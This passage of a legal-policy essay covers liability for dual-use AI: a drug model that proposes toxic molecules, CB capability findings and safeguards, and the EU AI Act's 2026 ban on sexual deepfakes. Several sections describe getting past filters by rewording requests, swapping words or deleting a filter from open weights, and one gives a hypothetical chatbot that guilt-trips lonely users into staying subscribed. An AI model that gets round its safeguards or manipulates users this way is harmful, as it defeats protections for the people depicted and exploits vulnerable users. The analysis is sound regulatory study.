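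So a developer's specific knowledge depends heavily on how hard it looks, which makes it a poor place to start the inquiry. A better rule would treat statistical knowledge as a reason to require precautions, and reserve complicity for suppliers who keep helping after they have learned, or deliberately avoided learning, what a particular customer is doing. Under that rule, a developer that expected a hundred attempts would have to build the filter and pay the reviewers, but it would not be an accomplice to the 19 people they missed. If it kept answering one of the 81 after a reviewer had read his messages and understood his plan, its position would be much closer to van Anraat's.

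How much precaution to require is a separate judgement. Hajdin (2024) proposes that courts weigh the harm from a supplier's assistance against its social benefits when deciding whether the supplier is complicit. This suits general-purpose models better than a test of knowledge alone, because nearly a billion people share the benefits and a single user may cause the harm. It would also give courts a great deal of discretion, because a judge would have to estimate both the harm and the benefits, and a single successful biological attack could outweigh years of help with homework.

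The government can also do for model developers what it did for Nvidia. If an intelligence service learns that ten of the hundred are using a certain model, it can give the developer their names. The developer then has the kind of information about those ten that a chemical trader has about a regular buyer, but it still can't identify the other ninety among a billion accounts.

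## A drug-discovery model that proposed toxic molecules

In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues (2022) warned other scientists that a company's model for finding new medicines could also find poisons. Drug developers use such models to propose molecules. The company normally set its model to avoid toxic ones, but for the experiment the researchers set it to favour toxicity. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents.

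Unlike van Anraat, the company had no customer whose plans it might have known. The model's ability to find poisons came from ordinary pharmaceutical work, because software can avoid toxic molecules only if it can predict which ones are toxic. The model already had this ability before the researchers changed the setting to search for toxic molecules.

### What the study did not show

The researchers did not synthesise any of the molecules, so nobody measured how poisonous they were. The list included known nerve agents, which suggests that the model was searching among the right kinds of molecules, but this doesn't show how many of the unfamiliar ones would be deadly, or even stable.

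A would-be poisoner also has to make the substance. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, lists the traditional obstacles as a lack of hands-on experience and the difficulty of getting ingredients and specialised equipment. The 2022 experiment tested none of these obstacles. It also did not test whether an amateur could have done the computing, because specialists ran the model.

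Some of the obstacles may be getting smaller. The working group describes software that plans how to make a molecule, and "cloud laboratories", where robots carry out experiments that customers order over the internet. It cites RAND, an American research institute, which counted 15 organisations running such laboratories. Someone who combined these services could in principle turn a design into a finished substance without handling any chemicals. But the group also found that automated laboratories were still most common in advanced research settings, and a laboratory can refuse a suspicious job. The 2022 study is good evidence that AI can list candidate poisons with very little effort, but it does little to show that anyone is closer to having a weapon.

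### Is the model a chemical weapon?

The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon has three parts, covering toxic chemicals, munitions and equipment. Anything that fits any one of them counts as a chemical weapon.

Neither a model nor a list of 40,000 molecules is a toxic chemical, because neither acts chemically on a living body. The treaty would cover any of the molecules as soon as someone made it, unless they intended it for a permitted purpose. The OPCW working group warns that thousands of chemicals related to known chemical warfare agents may be similarly lethal but "fall outside current control parameters". That is a fair worry about the Schedules, but the treaty's ban also covers toxic chemicals they don't list.

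Nor is a model a munition, since it releases nothing.

Equipment is the nearest fit, but the treaty covers only equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with the employment of" such munitions. To employ a munition is to fire it, drop it or otherwise set it off, so software for aiming gas shells would come closer to qualifying than the drug model does. The drug model fails the test because its makers designed it for medicine and because its work is finished long before anyone fires anything. For the second reason, even a model trained solely to invent nerve agents would not be a chemical weapon, though its training would be strong evidence of what its owner wanted.

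The treaty therefore doesn't cover the model itself. But member states also promise never to "develop" chemical weapons, which restricts what they do as well as what they possess. Suppose a defence ministry ran the same software for six hours to find a new gas to use as a weapon. It would not yet have a toxic chemical, but it would have begun a weapons programme. The treaty bans development and production separately, so development presumably includes some work done before production.

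The ministry's lawyers could reply that only developing a chemical weapon counts, and that a file of untested predictions is too early a stage to qualify. This argument would be stronger if the ministry had stopped at predictions. Either way, an inspector who searched the ministry's computers would find the same 40,000 molecules that the drug company had. With no drums or shells to examine, he would have to prove the purpose from orders, emails and budgets.

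### Does a warning count as a protective purpose?

The treaty permits protective purposes, defined as those "directly related" to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. Urbina and his colleagues had no toxic chemical, so they would need this exemption only if designing a molecule counts as developing a weapon. The exemption would also matter if another team repeated the work and made a small sample.

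There is a good argument that warning people is protective, since governments cannot prepare for poisons that nobody has thought of. The OPCW working group recommends that the organisation's own staff explore AI tools for mapping the chemicals that surround known warfare agents, and for finding ways to make such agents from ingredients that are not on the Schedules, so that they can find "blind spots" in the inspection system. If this is protective when the OPCW does it, a drug company's researchers can hardly have had a hostile purpose when they did something similar once to warn people.

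The argument against depends on the word "directly". A gas mask test protects the person who will wear the mask, whereas a warning protects people only if someone acts on it, and readers with worse intentions can also learn from it that the method works. The researchers would probably have a stronger case if they relied on research, which the treaty lists among the peaceful purposes without requiring a direct link to protection.

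What people do with such a list afterwards is a better check on their account of why they made it than the number of molecules it contains. Locking it away or handing it to a defence laboratory is consistent with a warning, while ordering the ingredients for the most lethal entry is not. A few dozen molecules would have proved the point as well as 40,000, but the model was producing about two a second, so the extra ones are weak evidence of motive.

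The researchers' good purpose also belongs only to them. Anyone who repeats the experiment will need a permitted purpose of his own.

### Could releasing such a model breach the treaty?

Suppose the company had put the version of its model that searches for toxic molecules online for anyone to download. Under Article I(1)(d), each member state promises never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids. This duty covers assistance, so it can apply even though the model is not itself a weapon. It binds states directly, and companies through national criminal law. For example, the American statute in the *Bond* case makes it a crime to knowingly assist or induce someone to break the ban.

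Encouraging and inducing mean influencing somebody's decision, so an advertisement that praised the model's nerve agents would qualify, but a scientific article warning about them would not. "Assist" is harder to interpret, because the treaty does not specify what the helper must know or want, and "in any way" could hardly be broader. Taken literally, the duty would cover a state library that lent a chemistry textbook to a poisoner. That reading can't be right, because under Article XI member states also undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for permitted purposes. Interpreters therefore have to read some mental element into "assist", and the candidates are those that courts have used for suppliers.

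A state that gave the model to a foreign weapons programme, knowing what the programme was for, would clearly be in breach on almost any reading, even though the software started out as a medicines tool. At the other extreme, a public university might release the ordinary version, which avoids toxic molecules, and one of 5,000 downloaders might secretly reverse that setting. If the university knew nothing about him and the other 4,999 wanted medicines, it would be hard to call the release assistance without also condemning a good deal of published chemistry.

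Releasing the version set to look for poisons falls somewhere between these cases. The publisher would not know of any particular poisoner, so it probably would not break a rule that required specific knowledge. It would be much more likely to break a foreseeability standard, because few people have a legitimate need for such a model, and those few, such as defence laboratories, could ask for it privately. There would also be nothing to assist until someone used the model for a prohibited activity, or at least started to.

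The choice of version matters less if a user can easily change the setting. If the change takes five minutes, the university has published practically the same thing as the careless company, and the only difference is that it has a better account of its reasons. Those reasons would decide the case under a purpose standard, whereas a foreseeability standard would give more weight to how easy the change is, since a reasonable publisher would have expected somebody to make it.

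### The OPCW's indicators and the user's purpose

The OPCW working group met throughout 2025 and reported in March 2026. It acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but still wants it to take part in discussions of AI rules, help with certification standards and talk to the companies that sell chemistry software.

The group also recommends a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse. It suggests looking for requests that involve scheduled chemicals or highly toxic structures "without legitimate purpose", repeated or escalating risky use of design software, and people who use anonymous access to hide their identity while doing sensitive work. The fourth sign is a rapid series of new precursors (the ingredients from which a chemical is made) with no clear commercial or research justification.

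These indicators apply the purpose test to the software's user rather than its maker. A vendor may have built the tool for legitimate customers, but the vendor's purpose doesn't affect whether a particular request is suspicious. One measure the group considers is for vendors to verify users' identities and, where appropriate, their affiliations and stated purposes before giving them access to advanced functions. The vendor's role would then be roughly that of an inspector at a chemical plant, except that the vendor would check a log of requests instead of a warehouse.

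Applying the test to the user rather than the model makes sense for a tool that thousands of people share, because the same model serves all their purposes at once. But requests are ambiguous evidence of purpose. If the OPCW's staff followed the group's own advice and mapped the chemicals around known warfare agents, they would repeatedly ask about highly toxic structures and move quickly through new precursors. From their requests alone, they would look like the people they were trying to stop. Only the word "legitimate" distinguishes the two, and nobody can establish legitimacy from the request itself.

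Perhaps for this reason, the formal recommendation uses slightly different wording, referring to someone acquiring or synthesising toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". Context is easier to check than purpose, because an authority can find out whether a person works in a laboratory with a relevant project. The recommendation also covers unintentional misuse by people who are careless or lack the expertise to see what they are doing. A strict purpose test would exempt them. The group can include them because its indicators are meant to start an inquiry, not to justify a conviction.

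The indicators will miss people who work offline. Some chemistry models are open-source, and users can install them on their own computers, where no vendor sees their requests. The group recommends paying special attention to platforms that the public can use without verification, and raising awareness among the companies behind them. That may persuade some vendors to add checks, but it won't affect copies people have already downloaded.

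### When a developer publishes the danger itself

The 2022 experiment departed from the drug-discovery model's normal use, but a general-purpose model has no normal use to serve as a baseline. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) promotes the model mainly for coding and knowledge work. In its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to synthesising existing chemical and biological weapons, but does not treat it as having "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel weapons.

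MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic model, explains that CB-2 would mean a well-resourced team could use a model to replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. The CB-1 finding concerns synthesis, the step that the 2022 study left out. The drug model proposed new molecules but could not help anyone make them, whereas the worry about Opus 5.5 is that it might help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon.

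This finding is very poor evidence that Anthropic has a hostile purpose. In *Grokster*, the Supreme Court looked for signs that the companies wanted to promote infringement. A company that discloses a danger and adds safeguards against it is doing nearly the opposite. Anthropic did go on to sell the model, but that shows only that it accepted the risk, and people accept risks they would much rather not have.

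It is better evidence of knowledge, but only of what the model can do. Even on that point the wording is cautious, since a company may "treat" a model as dangerous without being sure that it is. Anthropic had been more direct in June 2026 about another model, which it released in two forms. Fable 5, the version for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company wrote that it thought the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

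Neither statement shows that Anthropic knew what any particular customer was planning. Van Anraat's guilt depended on what he knew about Iraq, since any competent chemist knows that thiodiglycol can be used to make mustard gas. A published capability finding shows only that a developer knew what its model could do, and a prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer knew what the customer planned.

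The finding matters most for foreseeability, because a developer that has announced its model may help with known weapons cannot plausibly claim to be surprised when someone tries to use it that way. A court could then ask whether the developer's precautions were reasonable given what it had found. Anthropic would point out that it released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5, and a claimant would ask how well those safeguards worked.

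Going further and treating the finding as an admission would be a mistake, because it would reward developers for not testing, much as a rule that requires specific knowledge rewards them for not monitoring. Courts could avoid this by asking what reasonable tests would have revealed. They should also be careful about relying on the thresholds, because Anthropic sets them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. "Not CB-2" is a company's assessment against its own standard, and a judge would want to see the evidence behind it.

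The safeguards make the user's purpose relevant again. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Drug companies use toxicology to keep medicines from poisoning people, so barring the subject blocks them as well as people who want to make poisons. With Opus 5.5, organisations can apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program if the safeguards impede their biological research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

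This arrangement is structured much like the chemical weapons treaty. The company first defines a broad class of dangerous help by capability, then makes exceptions for people with an acceptable purpose. But a company that vets customers has no drums of chemicals or shells to check their claims against, so it has to rely largely on who they are and where they work, and Carol Anne Bond, who worked for a chemical manufacturer, would probably have passed.

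## The EU AI Act: intended purpose, and the 2026 ban on intimate and child-abuse imagery

Anthropic itself decides which customers have a good enough reason for it to relax its biology safeguards. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, also lets companies state what their AI systems are for, but their legal duties depend on the purpose they state. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to ban systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. This ban applies even if a company states a different purpose, as long as it should have foreseen that its system would produce such material.

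The Act mostly sorts AI systems by use, so somebody has to say what each system is for. Article 5 bans certain practices. Other systems, such as those that screen job applicants, count as "high-risk" and come with heavy duties.

### The provider's stated use

Under Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act, the provider's purpose is the one that counts. The article defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Those documents are therefore the evidence of the provider's intent. The current wording is in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

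This makes purpose much easier to establish than it was in van Anraat's trial, because the provider's private thoughts don't count. Suppose a company sells shops a camera system for counting customers, and its director quietly hopes they will also use it to guess who is likely to steal. Unless that hope appears in the company's materials, the system's intended purpose is counting customers.

Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The standard is objective. In the 2024 Act it mattered mainly after a system had already qualified as high-risk, because Article 9 then requires its provider to assess the risks of both proper use and foreseeable misuse. Foreseeable misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk. The maker of a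 spreadsheet assistant can easily foresee that some employers will use it to rank job applicants, but the assistant is not high-risk as long as the maker doesn't offer it for that purpose.

### When a customer changes the purpose

Under Article 25(1)(c), an employer or anyone else who changes the intended purpose of a system already on the market so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The rule expressly includes general-purpose systems.

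A staffing agency might subscribe to a general assistant that the seller describes as a tool for drafting letters, and set it up to score job applicants. The agency has then changed the assistant's purpose to one on the high-risk list, so it must manage the risks, keep technical documentation, arrange human oversight and have the system assessed for conformity with the Act. The seller is no longer the provider of that system.

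The purpose of a cylinder of chlorine changes in much the same way when someone new takes control of it. The approach suits general-purpose models quite well, because one customer's purpose doesn't affect the legal position of the others. Its weakness is that the agency probably doesn't know how the model works and cannot inspect it. The 2026 amendments, published as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), try to address this by requiring the original provider to hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. It could do so in one sentence of its terms of service, and the agency would still have all of the duties but could be left with very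 little of the information.

These and the other high-risk duties do not apply to recruitment tools until 2 December 2027, so nobody yet knows how courts will treat such a sentence.

### Objective or effect

Some of the bans in Article 5 depend less on the provider's description. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques also impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

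Because of the word "effect", a regulator does not have to prove that a company wanted to distort anyone's decisions. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot learns to make lonely users feel guilty when they try to cancel their subscriptions. If users stay and lose a great deal of money, the effect may exist even though no employee planned it. The company could still argue that nobody used the technique "purposefully". The Act doesn't specify whose purpose that word refers to, so the argument would have some force if the chatbot had learned the technique by itself.

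Other bans depend more on purpose, as the chemical weapons treaty does. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for listed objectives, such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. Employers may use AI to infer their staff's emotions only for medical or safety reasons. The same software could therefore be lawful when an airline checks whether a pilot is exhausted and unlawful when a call centre checks whether its staff are bored.

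### Where the Act looks at capability

The Act's rules for general-purpose models themselves mostly don't depend on purpose. The Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy, defines such a model as one that shows significant generality and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however the provider markets it. A developer therefore can't avoid the definition by describing its model as a tool for one task, such as writing poetry.

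Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb estimates this total as six times the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. One with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 3 × 10²⁵, three times the threshold.

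Like the January 2025 American export rule on model weights, this threshold does not depend on what a model is for. The provider of the larger model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Foreseeability still matters, because the definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety or fundamental rights.

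The Act therefore applies something close to a capability test to a general-purpose model, and a purpose test to the systems that companies build on it. This is a sensible way to handle weights that serve every purpose. A capability test is also easier to accept here than in a ban, because a developer whose model exceeds the threshold only has to take more care and can still sell it.

### Can a provider write its way out?

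If a provider's duties depend on what it says its system is for, it has an obvious reason to state a harmless purpose. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, and eight partner organisations raised this concern in June 2026. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), they warn that the scope of the high-risk duties becomes less predictable the more the Act relies on "provider framing".

One of their examples is the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Under the amended Act, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, convenience or quality control do not qualify. A company that makes software to set a conveyor belt's speed would therefore want to describe the software's purpose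 as throughput optimisation.

Another new provision, Article 6(1b), covers any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, such as software that could crush somebody's hand if it went wrong, regardless of what the provider calls it. EDRi welcomes this safeguard but still thinks companies will be able to present systems with serious consequences as mere efficiency tools. That concern is more convincing for harms such as surveillance or discrimination, which the provision does not address.

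Article 6(3) also lets the provider of a system in a high-risk area conclude that its own system poses no significant risk. The provider must document its reasoning, which the authorities can ask to see, and register the system in a public database. According to EDRi, the 2026 amendments removed from the public entry both the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the provider sells the system. The authorities can still check the claim, but it is harder for journalists and campaigners to do so.

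Lying about a system's purpose is a fairly poor strategy, because advertisements count as well as manuals and an authority can reject a description that doesn't match what the system does. A provider has much more to gain from an honest disclaimer. It can write "not for recruitment" in its terms, know that thousands of employers ignore them, and still leave the duties with those employers. The definition of intended purpose doesn't require the provider to act on that knowledge. The new bans on intimate and child-abuse imagery do impose a similar requirement, but only for those two kinds of output.

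### How the image ban came about

The Commission, which proposes EU laws, had presented the Digital Omnibus as a technical simplification of the AI Act. The bans were added during the negotiations. *En vigor la prohibición europea de generar 'deepfakes' sexuales y pornografía infantil* (2026), from the Spanish legal publication El Derecho, reports that Spain's government promoted them after social networks added AI tools that could produce sexual images from what women had posted on their own profiles. The article does not name a network, but the most likely candidate is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI developed and built into the social network X. *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), from the French magazine Entrevue, calls Grok one of the main sources of such material and says it contributed to millions of non-consensual sexually explicit images, some of them of minors. It does not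 say who counted the images, so the figure is best treated as an indication of scale.

Grok is a general chatbot, and its developer did not sell it as a tool for undressing people in images. A ban limited to systems intended for that purpose would probably have missed it.

National governments discussed the Spanish proposal in February 2026, and their remarks appear in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working paper that collects responses from 21 member states. Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the rest of the package. Finland also wanted to avoid delay and opposed adding any new prohibition. It said companies needed to know well before August which rules would apply. Slovenia supported Spain but warned against duplicating existing EU law. Ireland wanted to ban systems that "enable" the generation of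 such content and asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

Taken literally, Ireland's verb would have created a capability test, because almost any good image model enables someone to make such pictures. The final text is much narrower. Recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the regulation, expressly allows providers to keep developing the technical ability to generate and manipulate images. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, told Entrevue that instead of reprimanding platforms "we should tackle the technology behind it and ban it", but the legislators did not go quite that far.

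### Article 5(1a), clause by clause

The bans are in points (ba) and (bb) of Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in an earlier directive, regardless of consent. INHOPE, an association of hotlines that receive reports of child abuse images online, points out in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that AI can produce such material without starting from a photograph or video of a real child. Both bans apply to generating the material, even if nobody publishes it.

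Both points refer to an AI system "that generates or manipulates" the material. On its own, this phrase might cover any system that has ever done so, and perhaps any that could. Article 5(1a) narrows the scope by setting different conditions for providers and deployers.

Under Article 5(1a)(a)(i), a provider may not put a system on the market if generating the banned material is the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by the provider's own documents and advertising, so whether this clause applies depends on them.

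Under 5(1a)(a)(ii), a provider with an entirely lawful purpose can also break the law, if all of these conditions hold:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the banned output a reasonably foreseeable outcome.
- The outcome is reproducible.
- Nobody has to make a significant technical modification to get it.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the output, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and that correct misuse which somebody observes or reports.

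Under the first condition, a model's capability matters only as one factor that can make an outcome foreseeable. A provider whose model could produce the images does not break the rule if its safeguards are good enough.

The regulation does not define "reproducible", which presumably excludes freak results. If a forbidden request succeeds once in 20 attempts, someone who tries 50 times has about a 92% chance of getting the image, and most people would call that reproducible. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the same person has only about a 5% chance. But a million people who each tried once would still get about 1,000 images, though none of them could count on repeating the result. Regulators will have to decide whether to judge the system by what one persistent user can get from it or by what all its users can get together.

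The foreseeability clause goes further than the American law on suppliers. After *Cox*, a company can keep serving customers it knows are infringing copyright. Under Article 5(1a), a provider can be liable even if it knows of no victims, if it should have expected the images and took inadequate precautions. A provider also gains little by choosing not to look for misuse. It must act on reports from victims, and recital 12 mentions monitoring for misuse as a possible measure for providers that keep control of their systems, for instance through a web interface.

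Deployers have an easier rule, because 5(1a)(b) prohibits using a system only if the deployer uses it "for the purpose of" generating or manipulating the material. According to the recital, this doesn't cover accidental generation or lawful use of a badly protected system. If an advertising agency asks for a picture of a named model in a raincoat and the system returns a nude, the agency has not broken the ban, although the provider might have.

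This difference makes sense because a provider can improve a filter for all its customers, while a deployer may be unable to test the filter but knows what it wants from the system.

### The user at home

The ban on use has a gap, because the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out anyone who uses AI in the course of "a personal non-professional activity". Article 2(10) repeats the exclusion. The typical abuser is a man who uploads his neighbour's photograph to a nudification site at home, for his own gratification. Although his purpose is clear, he does not seem to be a deployer.

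He might become one by posting the pictures online. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing people's details on a public website was not a purely personal activity under data protection law, and a court could reason the same way here. Otherwise, victims must rely on other law. The amending regulation notes that the same conduct may break criminal law and that victims keep their remedies under national rules on privacy, dignity and the right to one's own image.

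This purpose test therefore largely leaves out the people whose purposes matter most, because it applies mainly to the supply of tools. That may be the best use of a product regulation, since an authority that inspects companies is poorly placed to investigate what people do in private. But saying that the EU has banned the "use" of these systems requires this qualification, which most news reports left out.

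### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, summarises the rule as requiring systems to have adequate technical safeguards before they can go on the EU market. This is slightly too broad, because software that could not foreseeably produce the banned images, such as a spam filter, needs no safeguards against them. For most image generators, though, whether the ban applies will depend on their safeguards.

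Recital 12 lists measures that a provider could take, including removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting certain uses, detecting abuse, and letting people report images. The measures must be reasonable for the specific system. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned output.

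That phrase is weaker than Article 5(1a), which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the output. A filter that blocks 99% of requests reduces the likelihood of such output but may not reliably prevent it. Courts use recitals to interpret EU law but cannot use them to override it, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the softer wording. The state of the art also changes, so a filter that is adequate today may be inadequate next year if a competitor builds a better one.

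The recital also requires providers to allow for foreseeable circumvention of their filters that involves no significant technical modification. Rewording a request plainly counts. If a system refuses to show a woman naked but produces the same picture when a user asks for it in medical language, the provider can't use the user's dishonesty as a defence.

Some images are outside the ban, however degrading they are. The ban doesn't cover a realistic picture that reveals no intimate parts and shows no sexually explicit activity, such as one that puts a colleague in a bikini without her consent. It also excludes cartoonish and physically impossible depictions. Under Article 5(1b), changing the background of an existing nude photograph doesn't count as manipulation, because it doesn't increase the exposure or change the sexual activity shown.

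Even a system built to generate intimate images of adults is lawful if the people depicted consent. An adult film company could offer a tool that generates explicit scenes of performers who have agreed to them, but the recital requires suitable means of reliably collecting and demonstrating their consent. A checkbox labelled "I have permission to use this photo" probably isn't good enough, since the person ticking it has a reason to lie.

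Testing causes a different problem, because the obvious way to find out whether a model will produce child abuse images is to try to generate them. Point (bb) makes an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, and recital 13 gives police work and testing for compliance with the ban as examples. This resembles the chemical weapons treaty's exemption for protective purposes. Since the defence depends on national law, a tester who is protected in one member state may not be protected in another.

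### Three systems under the text

A website offers to "undress anyone" for €5 a picture. Its advertising states the intended purpose, so the provider breaks the ban in Article 5(1a)(a)(i) regardless of its safeguards. The Act applies even if the provider is based outside the EU, as long as it puts the system on the EU market.

Suppose the owner renames the site a virtual swimwear shop and adds a warning against misuse, but the software still removes clothes. If the advertising has really changed, the intended purpose becomes harder to prove. But the provider is still in breach under 5(1a)(a)(ii), because the site's user-facing functions make the outcome foreseeable and easy to repeat, and it has no safeguards beyond the warning. The foreseeability clause applies however the provider describes the product, which also answers the objection that a provider can avoid the ban by changing its description.

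The next system is a general image editor that millions of people use for holiday photographs and product pictures. It blocks a list of forbidden words, but users soon find substitutes that work nearly every time and share them online. The developer never wanted the editor to produce the banned imagery and forbids it in the terms of service, so the intended purpose is lawful. However, the imagery is foreseeable, reproducible and takes no technical skill to make. A word list is also well below the state of the art if other companies check the finished image before showing it. The developer is very likely in breach, and its position gets worse if it ignores complaints.

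Most customers who use the tool are not at risk of breaking the ban. A furniture shop that uses it to edit pictures of sofas has a lawful purpose. If the shop's owner uses it to edit pictures of an employee to humiliate her at work, he has a prohibited purpose and would have trouble calling it a personal activity.

An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is harder to judge. Suppose the developer removed sexual images from the training data and trained the model to refuse requests for them, but a user then trains it further on several thousand explicit pictures until it produces nudes of real people. The original developer has a good defence if this further training is a "significant technical modification", as it seems to be on a natural reading, though the regulation doesn't specify how much work is significant. If instead the model was trained on explicit images and its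 only safeguard was a separate filter, a user could disable the filter by deleting one line of code. Few people would call that change significant, so cleaning the training data protects a developer that releases weights much better than adding a filter does.

Releasing a system under an open-source licence does not exempt it from Article 5. Under the recital, however, which corrective measures are reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes the system. A developer cannot retrieve copies from thousands of private computers, but it could correct its own version and warn the sites that host altered ones. One could also argue on technical grounds that the ban does not cover model weights released on their own, because Article 5 applies to AI systems, and under a recital of the original 2024 Act a model only becomes a system when somebody adds further components, such as a user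 interface.

The user who altered the model could become a provider. If he sells access to his version as a nudifier, he is in the same position as the website. If he uploads it for free as a hobby, he may not have placed it on the market, because the Act's definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". If he keeps it at home, he probably isn't a deployer, and only a strained reading would make him a provider. So when a model's weights are open, the person with the bad purpose may well escape the ban, while the developer has to show that it took enough care.

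Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, made it a criminal offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator "made or adapted" for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This wording has no equivalent of the EU's foreseeability clause. A general image model with a weak filter falls outside it, however many offenders use the model, because nobody made or adapted it for that purpose. A version trained on abuse images is covered, and anyone who knowingly keeps a copy commits an offence. The relevant purpose is the one for which somebody made or adapted the tool, and it still counts when someone else acquires the tool. The British offence therefore suits altered open-weight models better than the EU ban does, but it does not cover careless developers.

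### Criticism and first enforcement

EDRi and its partners accept that these images cause severe harm but object to the way the EU banned them. The Act already has a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices yearly, and they say legislators bypassed it with a rushed addition to a package that otherwise weakens the law. They also point out that European companies can still develop a prohibited system and export it.

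Their main criticism of the text concerns general-purpose systems. They think it is important in theory to separate intended output, foreseeable output and deliberate use, but they argue that a developer should not be liable simply because somebody can jailbreak, adapt or misuse its product. The final wording partly meets this objection, since good safeguards protect a provider if somebody still manages to abuse its system. But a jailbreak that uses only clever wording involves no technical modification, so a provider that failed to anticipate it could still be in breach.

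EDRi also expects companies to filter too much, and they have a financial reason to. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be €700 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Blocking a sex education picture or a consenting adult's own photograph costs the company almost nothing by comparison. The text requires a provider to prevent banned images but includes no matching duty to allow lawful ones. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, is more favourable, and told Entrevue that the ban should at least force large companies to think harder about protective measures.

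The bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, and national authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and systems embedded in very large online platforms. It would therefore probably supervise Grok on X, while national authorities would normally handle a small nudification website. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so providers do not yet have a final official interpretation of "reproducible" or "significant technical modification".

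Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, warned that it would not hesitate to hold providers to account if they did too little, according to Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026). The Commission first used another law, however, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. On the day the bans took effect, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. The question is useful even if none of these companies has made such an app or wants anyone to use one, because they control how most people find and install them.

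A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but the purpose test is unlikely to be the obstacle, since owners who advertise nudification have already declared their sites' intended purpose. The authorities still have to find these owners, who may be outside the EU, and make them pay or stop.

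## Users who hide their purpose: the 2025 Claude espionage campaign

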